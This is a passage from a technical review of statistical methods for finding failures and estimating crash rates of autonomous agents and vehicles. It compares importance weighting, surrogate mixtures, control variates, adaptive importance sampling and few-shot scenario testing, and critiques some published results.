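The copies also train on balanced batches, which change how often failures appear. To adjust for this, IRTest multiplies the weight of each failure by the failure rate in testing divided by the natural failure rate, and the weight of each success by the same ratio of success rates. Suppose the natural failure rate is 3% and a fifth of flagged scenarios end in failure, so that about 19% of all tests do. A failure then has a weight of about 0.67 in a flagged scenario and about 128 in an unflagged one. In 5,000 tests, there would be about 955 flagged failures and only two or three unflagged ones, but those two or three would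 carry a third of the total weight of all failures. The copies would learn something quite different if chance produced no unflagged failures, or six.

Calculating these weights requires the share of scenarios flagged and both failure rates. The tester doesn't know the agent's true rates, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from the surrogate agents' held-out data. The weights would therefore be wrong for an agent that fails much less often than the surrogates.

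They report that importance weighting generally improves AP. That is true at their recommended setting, an ε of 0.05 and a cut-off of 0.5. In the landmark game, AP ended at 0.658 with weighting and 0.509 without. But across all the settings they tried, final AP was higher with weighting in 8 of the 15 comparisons, lower in 6 and the same in 1. For the walker, it was lower in 4 of 5.

### The mixture's head start

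After 10,000 tests, mixing had a higher AP than retraining on all three tasks. Yang and colleagues report improvements of 40% in the pursuit game, 154% in the landmark game and 7% for the walker, and conclude that mixing is the better choice when tests are limited.

However, one of the three predictors in the mixture had learned from the agent under test. The researchers included it deliberately so that they would know the correct weights, which were 1 for that predictor and 0 for the others. After 150,000 tests, that predictor's weight had reached 1.00, 0.94 and 0.93 on the three tasks, which shows that the method can pick out a good predictor when there is one. A tester with a new agent doesn't have such a predictor, and retraining had started from one that had never learned from the agent.

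The effect is visible before the first test:

| Task | Mixing, no tests | Mixing, 10,000 tests | Retraining, no tests | Retraining, 10,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuit game | 0.129 | 0.146 | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Landmark game | 0.468 | 0.541 | 0.119 | 0.213 |
| Walker | 0.195 | 0.223 | 0.182 | 0.208 |

In both games, an equal mixture had a higher AP before any tests than a retrained network had after 10,000. That margin was about 60% of the mixture's final lead in the pursuit game and almost 80% in the landmark game. The tests raised AP slightly more under retraining than under mixing in both games (0.023 against 0.017, and 0.094 against 0.073), although it is easier to improve on a lower starting point. Only the walker's mixture began below the AP that retraining reached, and its final AP differed little from retraining's.

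A fairer comparison would leave out the predictor trained on the agent under test, or let retraining start from it too. Yang and colleagues caution that the mixture needs at least one predictor that performs well, or several that perform well together. If it has neither, they suggest retraining the predictors before mixing them, but their experiments don't show how the method performs then.

Mixing avoided the loss of recall. At the recommended setting, recall rose from 64% to 71% in the pursuit game, from 62% to 80% in the landmark game and from 42% to 61% for the walker, while precision stayed about the same or fell slightly. The unchanged predictors can't become stricter the way a retrained network does. For a tester who must not miss failures, mixing's recall may be a better reason to use it than its AP.

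### Working with about a hundred tests

Running 10,000 tests is quick only in a fast simulator. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on three tabletop tasks, and each trial took about a minute, including the time to set up the table. At that rate, 10,000 trials would take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and 150,000 would take more than a year. They set their budget at 100 trials. IRTest first updates its predictor after 5,000 tests, so a tester with the same budget would finish before the first update. A tester could update more often, but the published experiments don't cover this.

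As of October 2026, IRTest seems to have no published successor, but other studies from 2026 have trained surrogates on far fewer tests. Liao and colleagues trained their surrogate from scratch. Their scenarios varied only the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, which gave 723 to 804 combinations per task. They ran the robot arm in every combination, for a total of 2,331 trials, and then used the recorded results to simulate different ways of choosing 100 trials. Each simulated evaluation began with 30 random trials.

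One of their surrogates was a *deep ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. Where the networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain, so the tester can choose trials that should reduce the disagreement. This gives a neural surrogate the uncertainty estimate that IRTest's sampling rule lacks. Across the surrogates and selection rules they tried, choosing trials in this way typically matched random testing's lowest error with 20 to 40 fewer trials. This reduction is useful but much smaller than those reported for rare failures in simulation. Random testing was a strong baseline because the researchers wanted to predict the arm's performance everywhere, including where it did well. They also graded partial progress on each task, so every trial gave more information than a pass or a failure would.

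Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, also train a neural surrogate on the system under test alone, but keep a cheaper stand-in available throughout. The stand-in can be a simulator or a related agent. To judge a scenario, they look at others close to it and calculate

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat y_i - \beta\,y_i\bigr) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j$$

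Here ŷ is the surrogate's prediction for the real system, and y is the danger measured on the stand-in. The first sum covers the n scenarios that have both values, and the second covers k more scenarios run only on the stand-in. The factor β is larger when ŷ and y vary together more closely, and is near zero if they are unrelated.

Suppose the surrogate's predictions for five nearby scenarios average 0.40, and the stand-in's results for the same five average 0.50. Twenty more runs of the stand-in average 0.60, which suggests that the five were milder than the neighbourhood as a whole. With β at 0.6, the estimate rises to 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.36, or 0.46. The correction reduces the noise in the estimate but, as Parashar and colleagues state, it doesn't remove the surrogate's own bias. If the surrogate wrongly rates the whole neighbourhood as safe, the estimate will on average be wrong too. Forgetting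 is less of a concern, because the method never stores the stand-in's results in the surrogate's weights.

They also compared results with and without the stand-in, a comparison that is missing for IRTest. In a task that looks for errors in a car's perception system, 24% of the tests chosen with the stand-in exceeded the lower of two failure thresholds, compared with 14% when the same number of extra surrogate predictions replaced the stand-in. The correlation between the stand-in and the surrogate was about 0.5 in that task. In a driving task where the correlation was about 0.15 in the dangerous regions, the stand-in made little difference.

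Parashar and colleagues ran only 30 tests with a four-legged robot, 10 of them random. About 60% of the tests counted as failures, compared with 50% for the Gaussian process method of Sinha and colleagues. The difference was clearer for the most severe failures, at about 20% compared with none. These figures are rough because they are averages over two repeats. The scenario also had only three parameters, so it was easier to learn from so few tests than the walker, which had ten, or the games, which had sixty.

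A tester who updates a surrogate also needs a way to tell whether it is improving. *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026) studies surrogates that a program updates while searching for good candidates in scientific discovery. In controlled experiments, overall accuracy could improve without the search making better choices, because the improvement was in places that didn't affect those choices. The same could happen in agent testing. AP over natural scenarios measures how well a predictor ranks failures in general, so a tester would also want to count the different failures the updated predictor finds. Yang and colleagues report failure rates and show examples, but don't count the distinct kinds of failure.

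## Correcting the failure-rate estimate instead of the surrogate

A tester can estimate a failure rate without correcting the surrogate's mistakes by limiting their effect on the estimate. The usual first step is to draw tests from a mixture of several surrogates' sampling distributions, so that a failure missed by one surrogate still turns up if another predicts it. However, poor surrogates in the mixture waste tests. *Control variates* make up for much of this waste by adjusting the results after testing.

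### Subtracting a term that averages zero

Suppose surrogate j would draw scenario x with probability q_j(x), and the tester gives that surrogate a share a_j of the mixture. Scenario x then comes up with probability

$$q(x) = \sum_j a_j\,q_j(x)$$

Each result y counts y·p(x)/q(x), as in ordinary importance sampling. For every test, the tester can also calculate how much more often surrogate j would have drawn that scenario than the mixture does:

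$$Z_j(x) = \frac{q_j(x)}{q(x)} - 1$$

Over many tests from the mixture, this quantity averages zero, whatever the agent does:

$$\sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{q_j(x)}{q(x)} - 1\right) = \sum_x q_j(x) - \sum_x q(x) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a fixed multiple of Z_j from each result therefore leaves the expected estimate unchanged, but it can make the results much less spread out. The adjusted estimate is

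$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} - \sum_j b_j\,Z_j(x_i)\right]$$

A linear regression of the weighted results on the Z terms gives the multiples b_j that leave the least spread, and its intercept is the estimated failure rate. Fitting b_j and estimating the rate from the same results adds a small bias, which *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes as ordinarily negligible.

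The earlier invented example has four cut-ins, A to D, with natural frequencies of 0.989, 0.01, 0.0008 and 0.0002. The real car crashes only in C and D, so its crash rate is 0.001. The first surrogate also crashes only in C and D, while the second crashes only in B. Each surrogate has half the weight in the mixture, which never draws A.

| Cut-in | q₁ | q₂ | Mixture | Weighted result | Z₁ | Adjusted result (b₁ = 0.001) |
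| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.002 | +1 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | +1 | 0.001 |

Before the adjustment, half the tests return 0 and half return 0.002, and the tester needs about 96 tests for a relative half-width of 0.2. After the adjustment, every test returns the true rate, so the tester needs only enough tests to fit b₁. The adjustment leaves out Z₂ because it always equals −Z₁ here. In general, one of the Z terms is redundant.

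Yang and colleagues cite a theorem that makes this more general. With the best values of b_j, the variance is at most

$$\min_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n\,a_j}$$

where σ_j² is the variance of one weighted result when the tester uses surrogate j alone. With three equally weighted surrogates, the tester needs at most three times as many tests as with the best one, however bad the other two are, and does not have to know which one is best.

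The gain is small when each surrogate predicts only some of the crashes. Suppose the first surrogate crashes only in C, and the second crashes in B and D. The adjustment then reduces the number of tests only from about 420 to 380. Most of the variance comes from rare crashes in D, which have a weighted result of 0.02. Z₁ has the same value in D as in the harmless B, and the regression can't separate two scenarios if their Z terms are the same.

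### Long drives

In a long drive, the mixture makes a new draw at every time step, and any of the surrogates could supply the distribution for that draw. The full set of control terms therefore contains one term for every possible sequence of surrogates. With three surrogates, a starting state and 201 time steps, there are 3²⁰², or roughly 10⁹⁶, terms, which is far too many for a regression.

The *sparse* version uses only the critical moments of a drive. It builds on the adversarial traffic that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2021, in which the surrounding cars behave naturally except at the few moments when a surrogate predicts a possible crash. At all other moments the mixture and the natural distribution are the same, so there is nothing to correct. With three surrogates, two critical moments give 9 terms and nine give 19,683. Because the number of terms varies from drive to drive,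 Yang and colleagues group the drives by number of critical moments, run a separate regression in each group and add up the results. For drives with ten or more critical moments, they use only the first nine.

#### The overtaking experiments

They tested this on an overtaking task. The car under test is in the right-hand lane, catching up with a slower car in the left-hand lane that may cut in front of it. A crash means the car under test hits the other car from behind. A drive lasts up to 20 seconds, with a decision every tenth of a second, and takes more than 1,400 numbers to describe. The three surrogates were the intelligent driver model (IDM) and two versions of the full velocity difference model. The surrounding cars' behaviour came from recordings of drivers in Michigan.

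An earlier study, *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022), used a simpler version of the task in which formulas also governed the surrounding traffic. The table shows the number of tests each method needed. The first row comes from a single run, and the second gives averages over 200 reshuffles of the recorded results.

| Traffic | Relative half-width | Natural traffic | Equal mixture of surrogates | Mixture with sparse control variates |
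| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formulas | 0.1 | 55,000 | 385 | 12 |
| Recorded driving | 0.3 | 120 million | 8.7 million | 1.3 million |

In the simpler task, the average saving over 100 repeats was 28-fold compared with the unadjusted mixture. With recorded driving, it was 6.8-fold for a car identical to one of the surrogates. When the researchers changed one setting in that car's formula to each of eleven other values, the savings were all larger, up to 13-fold. They explain that a mismatch between car and surrogate harms the unadjusted estimate more than the adjusted one. For a version of IDM calibrated separately, the saving was 7.3-fold. Every car in both studies used IDM, though with different parameters, so neither study tested the method on a car that drives by different rules.

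#### A problem with the reported savings

These savings may not be real. The proof that control variates work requires the tester to know the average of each Z term without relying on the tests. That average is zero over all drives, but within a group of drives with, say, four critical moments, it isn't zero and depends on how the real car responds. In both studies, the printed algorithm instead subtracts each term's average over the tests in the group. After this subtraction, the regression's intercept is exactly the plain average of the weighted results, as in the second study's formula. The estimate is therefore the same as without control variates, and only its measured spread gets smaller.

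In the example of the four cut-ins, suppose 60 of 100 tests happen to fall in C or D and 40 in B. The plain average is 0.0012. Z₁ averages 0.2 in this sample, but the tester knows its true average is 0, so the proper adjustment subtracts 0.001 × 0.2 from the plain average and gives exactly 0.001. If the tester first subtracts the sample average of 0.2 from Z₁, the estimate stays at 0.0012. The regression still fits every result perfectly, so the measured uncertainty is zero even though the estimate is 20% too high.

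If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the adjusted method needs as many tests as the unadjusted mixture to reach the same actual precision. Both studies count tests until the measured half-width is small enough. It would be better to repeat the whole procedure and check whether the estimates vary less, but neither study reports doing this. A regression with more terms than tests also fits the tests in its group perfectly even if it is wrong, which is another reason to doubt a half-width based on 12 tests.

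A tester could avoid the problem by not grouping the drives. The ratio q_j/q for a whole drive, with surrogate j used at every critical moment, averages exactly 1 for any car. But this approach gives only one term per surrogate, so it would probably remove less of the variance.

### Changing the mixture during testing

*Adaptive importance sampling* changes how often the tester draws each scenario as results come in. Each result keeps the weight that was correct when the tester drew it:

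$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{r_i(x_i)}$$

Here r_i is the sampling distribution for test i. Because r_i depends only on earlier results, each new test has the right expected value when the tester draws it, so the estimate stays unbiased. This also requires r_i to be above zero wherever the agent can fail.

In the example with a perfect first surrogate, half the tests are wasted on B. A tester who notices this and raises the first surrogate's share from 50% to 90% needs about 11 tests from then on instead of 96. Feng and colleagues' adaptive library also changes the sampling distribution in response to results, but it does so by correcting the surrogate in individual scenarios. Adjusting only the shares of a few fixed surrogates is cruder, but it works for scenarios with far more parameters because there are only a few shares to learn.

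*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* applies this idea to the overtaking task. For every situation s and every move u by the surrounding cars, each surrogate gives a crash probability Q_j(s, u). The method estimates Q(s, u) for the real car and uses least squares to find the weights that bring the surrogates' weighted average closest to that estimate. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of fit to combine failure predictors in IRTest.

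The method learns Q with a table-based form of dense reinforcement learning. Each training drive starts in a situation that is dangerous according to at least one surrogate, and the program updates Q only in such situations. It chooses moves by a score. A move scores high if people make it often and either its estimated Q differs greatly, in relative terms, from the surrogates' average or the program has rarely tried it. The program refits the shares after each drive and stops once they settle. Q doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, because the program uses it only to fit the shares. The tester then keeps the shares fixed and estimates the crash rate in a new series of tests.

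The experiments covered three simulated cars, one of them trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average number of tests needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3.

| Car under test | Natural traffic | Equal shares | Fitted shares | Tests to fit the shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDM, identical to one surrogate | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million | 38,000 |
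| IDM, calibrated separately | 70 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million | 49,000 |
| Learned driver | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million | 35,000 |

The adaptive method needed 37%, 19% and 35% fewer tests than equal shares, including the tests used for fitting. For the first car, the fit correctly put 95% of the weight on the identical surrogate. For the learned driver, it put 65% on the same surrogate and 33% on another.

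Using several surrogates mattered more than fitting the share of each. When the researchers tested the first car in traffic based on a single, more cautious surrogate, the estimate did not converge to the crash rate found in natural traffic, because the traffic rarely produced the crashes that this surrogate avoids. With equal shares of all three surrogates, the estimates for all three cars converged to the right values and needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests than natural traffic. Even with fitted shares, the method takes more than a million tests, which is only possible in a simulator.

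### Testing with twenty scenarios or fewer

A government agency that tests physical cars may be able to afford only a handful of runs. Twenty random cut-ins would be almost useless, since a car that crashes in 3 of every 1,000 would get through all of them 94% of the time and appear to have a crash rate of zero. *Few-shot testing* chooses a small, fixed set of scenarios in advance and gives each one a weight:

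$$\hat m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,P(F \mid x_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

In the version from *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), each test represents all the scenarios closer to it than to any other test and is weighted by their combined natural frequency. If the cut-ins that one test represents make up 0.2% of all cut-ins and the car crashes in that test, the estimated failure rate rises by 0.002.

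Each surrogate's crash rate is known, so a program can calculate the error that any set of tests would give in estimating it. The program starts from a random set and adjusts the tests to minimize the largest error across the surrogates. Most of the tests end up near the edges of the surrogates' crash regions, where the surrogates disagree. A few tests with very large weights cover the safe region.

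*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* replaces distance with a similarity measure that a neural network learns from the surrogates' results. The method can then divide a scenario's natural frequency among several tests instead of assigning all of it to the nearest one.

#### The error bound

Both studies used four versions of IDM, from cautious to aggressive, as surrogates. They consider every car whose crash probabilities are a weighted average of those four:

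$$P(F \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j\,P_j(F \mid x), \qquad c_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

The error for such a car is the same weighted average of the four surrogates' errors, so it is guaranteed not to exceed the largest of them, E_max, however few tests there are. With ten tests, the learned version had an E_max of 0.000149. The researchers generated 1,000 artificial cars from the set, with crash rates between 0.00046 and 0.0049, and every error was within this limit. For the safest car, the limit allows an error of 32% of its crash rate.

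Real cars are unlikely to belong to this set. The simulated cars in these studies are deterministic, so the probability that one crashes in a given cut-in is either 0 or 1. Averaging two different surrogates gives a fraction wherever one crashes and the other doesn't. A deterministic car therefore belongs to the set only if it crashes in exactly the same cut-ins as one of the four surrogates.

For a car outside the set, the limit has two more terms:

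$$|\hat m - m| \le E_{\max} + \Bigl|\sum_i w_i\,\Delta(x_i)\Bigr| + \Bigl|\sum_x p(x)\,\Delta(x)\Bigr|$$

Here Δ(x) is the real car's crash probability minus that of a car in the set. The first extra term depends on which tests the program chooses, and both studies try to reduce it by penalising tests whose neighbours behave differently. The second is a difference in crash rates between the real car and a car in the set, and it doesn't depend on which tests are chosen. A tester doesn't know either term beforehand, so the formula no longer guarantees any particular accuracy.

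With ten tests on each of three more versions of IDM, the learned version had average errors of 0.00061, 0.00038 and 0.00020, all larger than the 0.000149 that the researchers could guarantee inside the set. The next table gives average errors as percentages of the true crash rate. The researchers repeated each method 1,000 times from different random starts.

| Crash rate | Evenly spread, 20 tests | Distance, 20 tests | Learned similarity, 20 tests | Learned similarity, 5 tests |
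| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 in 1,000 | 59% | 28% | 13% | 24% |
| 1.4 in 1,000 | 62% | 33% | 14% | 42% |
| 0.7 in 1,000 | 76% | 50% | 23% | 35% |

An average error of 13% to 23% from twenty tests is small enough to distinguish a car that crashes 3 times per 1,000 from one that crashes 0.7 times per 1,000. But an agency would use only one set of tests, and its error could be well above the average. For the three cars, the worst 1% of twenty-test sets had errors of at least 31%, 52% and 43%. The conditions are also favourable, because the cars use the same formula as the surrogates and a cut-in has only two parameters. The learned version compares every test with every possible scenario, so its computation grows with the number of scenarios.

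### What each method needs

Control variates and adaptive importance sampling both need surrogates whose sampling probabilities the tester can calculate exactly. They also need enough tests to produce a fair number of failures. Few-shot testing needs far fewer tests but much more confidence in the surrogates, because it replaces evidence about the real car with the assumption that similar scenarios have similar outcomes.

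| Method | Tests of the real agent in the experiments | Is the estimate unbiased? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control variates | 12 to 1.3 million, if the reported savings are real | Almost, if the tester knows the average of each term |
| Adaptive importance sampling | 1.5 to 3.7 million | Yes, if every possible failure keeps some chance of being drawn |
| Few-shot testing | 5 to 20 | No |

Repeating the same few-shot tests on a deterministic car gives the same error every time. With the other two methods, more tests bring the estimate closer to the truth, though that can take a very long time.

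### Failures that no surrogate flags

All three methods depend on at least one surrogate predicting each important kind of failure. The convergence proof in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* assumes that the surrogates together identify every situation that is dangerous for the car under test.

In the four cut-ins, suppose the first surrogate crashes only in C and the second only in B, so neither flags D. If the tester draws only from B and C, the weighted results are 0.0016 for C and 0 for B. The control variate changes both to 0.0008, so every test gives a crash rate that is 20% too low. The adjustment has also removed the spread that might have made the tester cautious.

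Drawing 5% of the tests from the natural distribution makes the estimate unbiased again. But D comes up only once in 100,000 tests, and each crash there counts as 20, while the true crash rate is 0.001. The tester would need about 384,000 tests for a half-width of 0.2, four times as many as with random testing. Control variates can't reduce this number. Neither surrogate flags A or D, so every Z term has the same value in A as in D, and nearly all the tests with that value are harmless runs of A. Refitting the shares doesn't help either, because no combination of the two surrogates draws D. A few-shot set would include D only by chance, and if it didn't, D would be given the result of the test it most resembles.

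Drawing more tests from the natural distribution helps, as it does with other incomplete libraries. When half of the tests come from that distribution, about 39,000 are enough.
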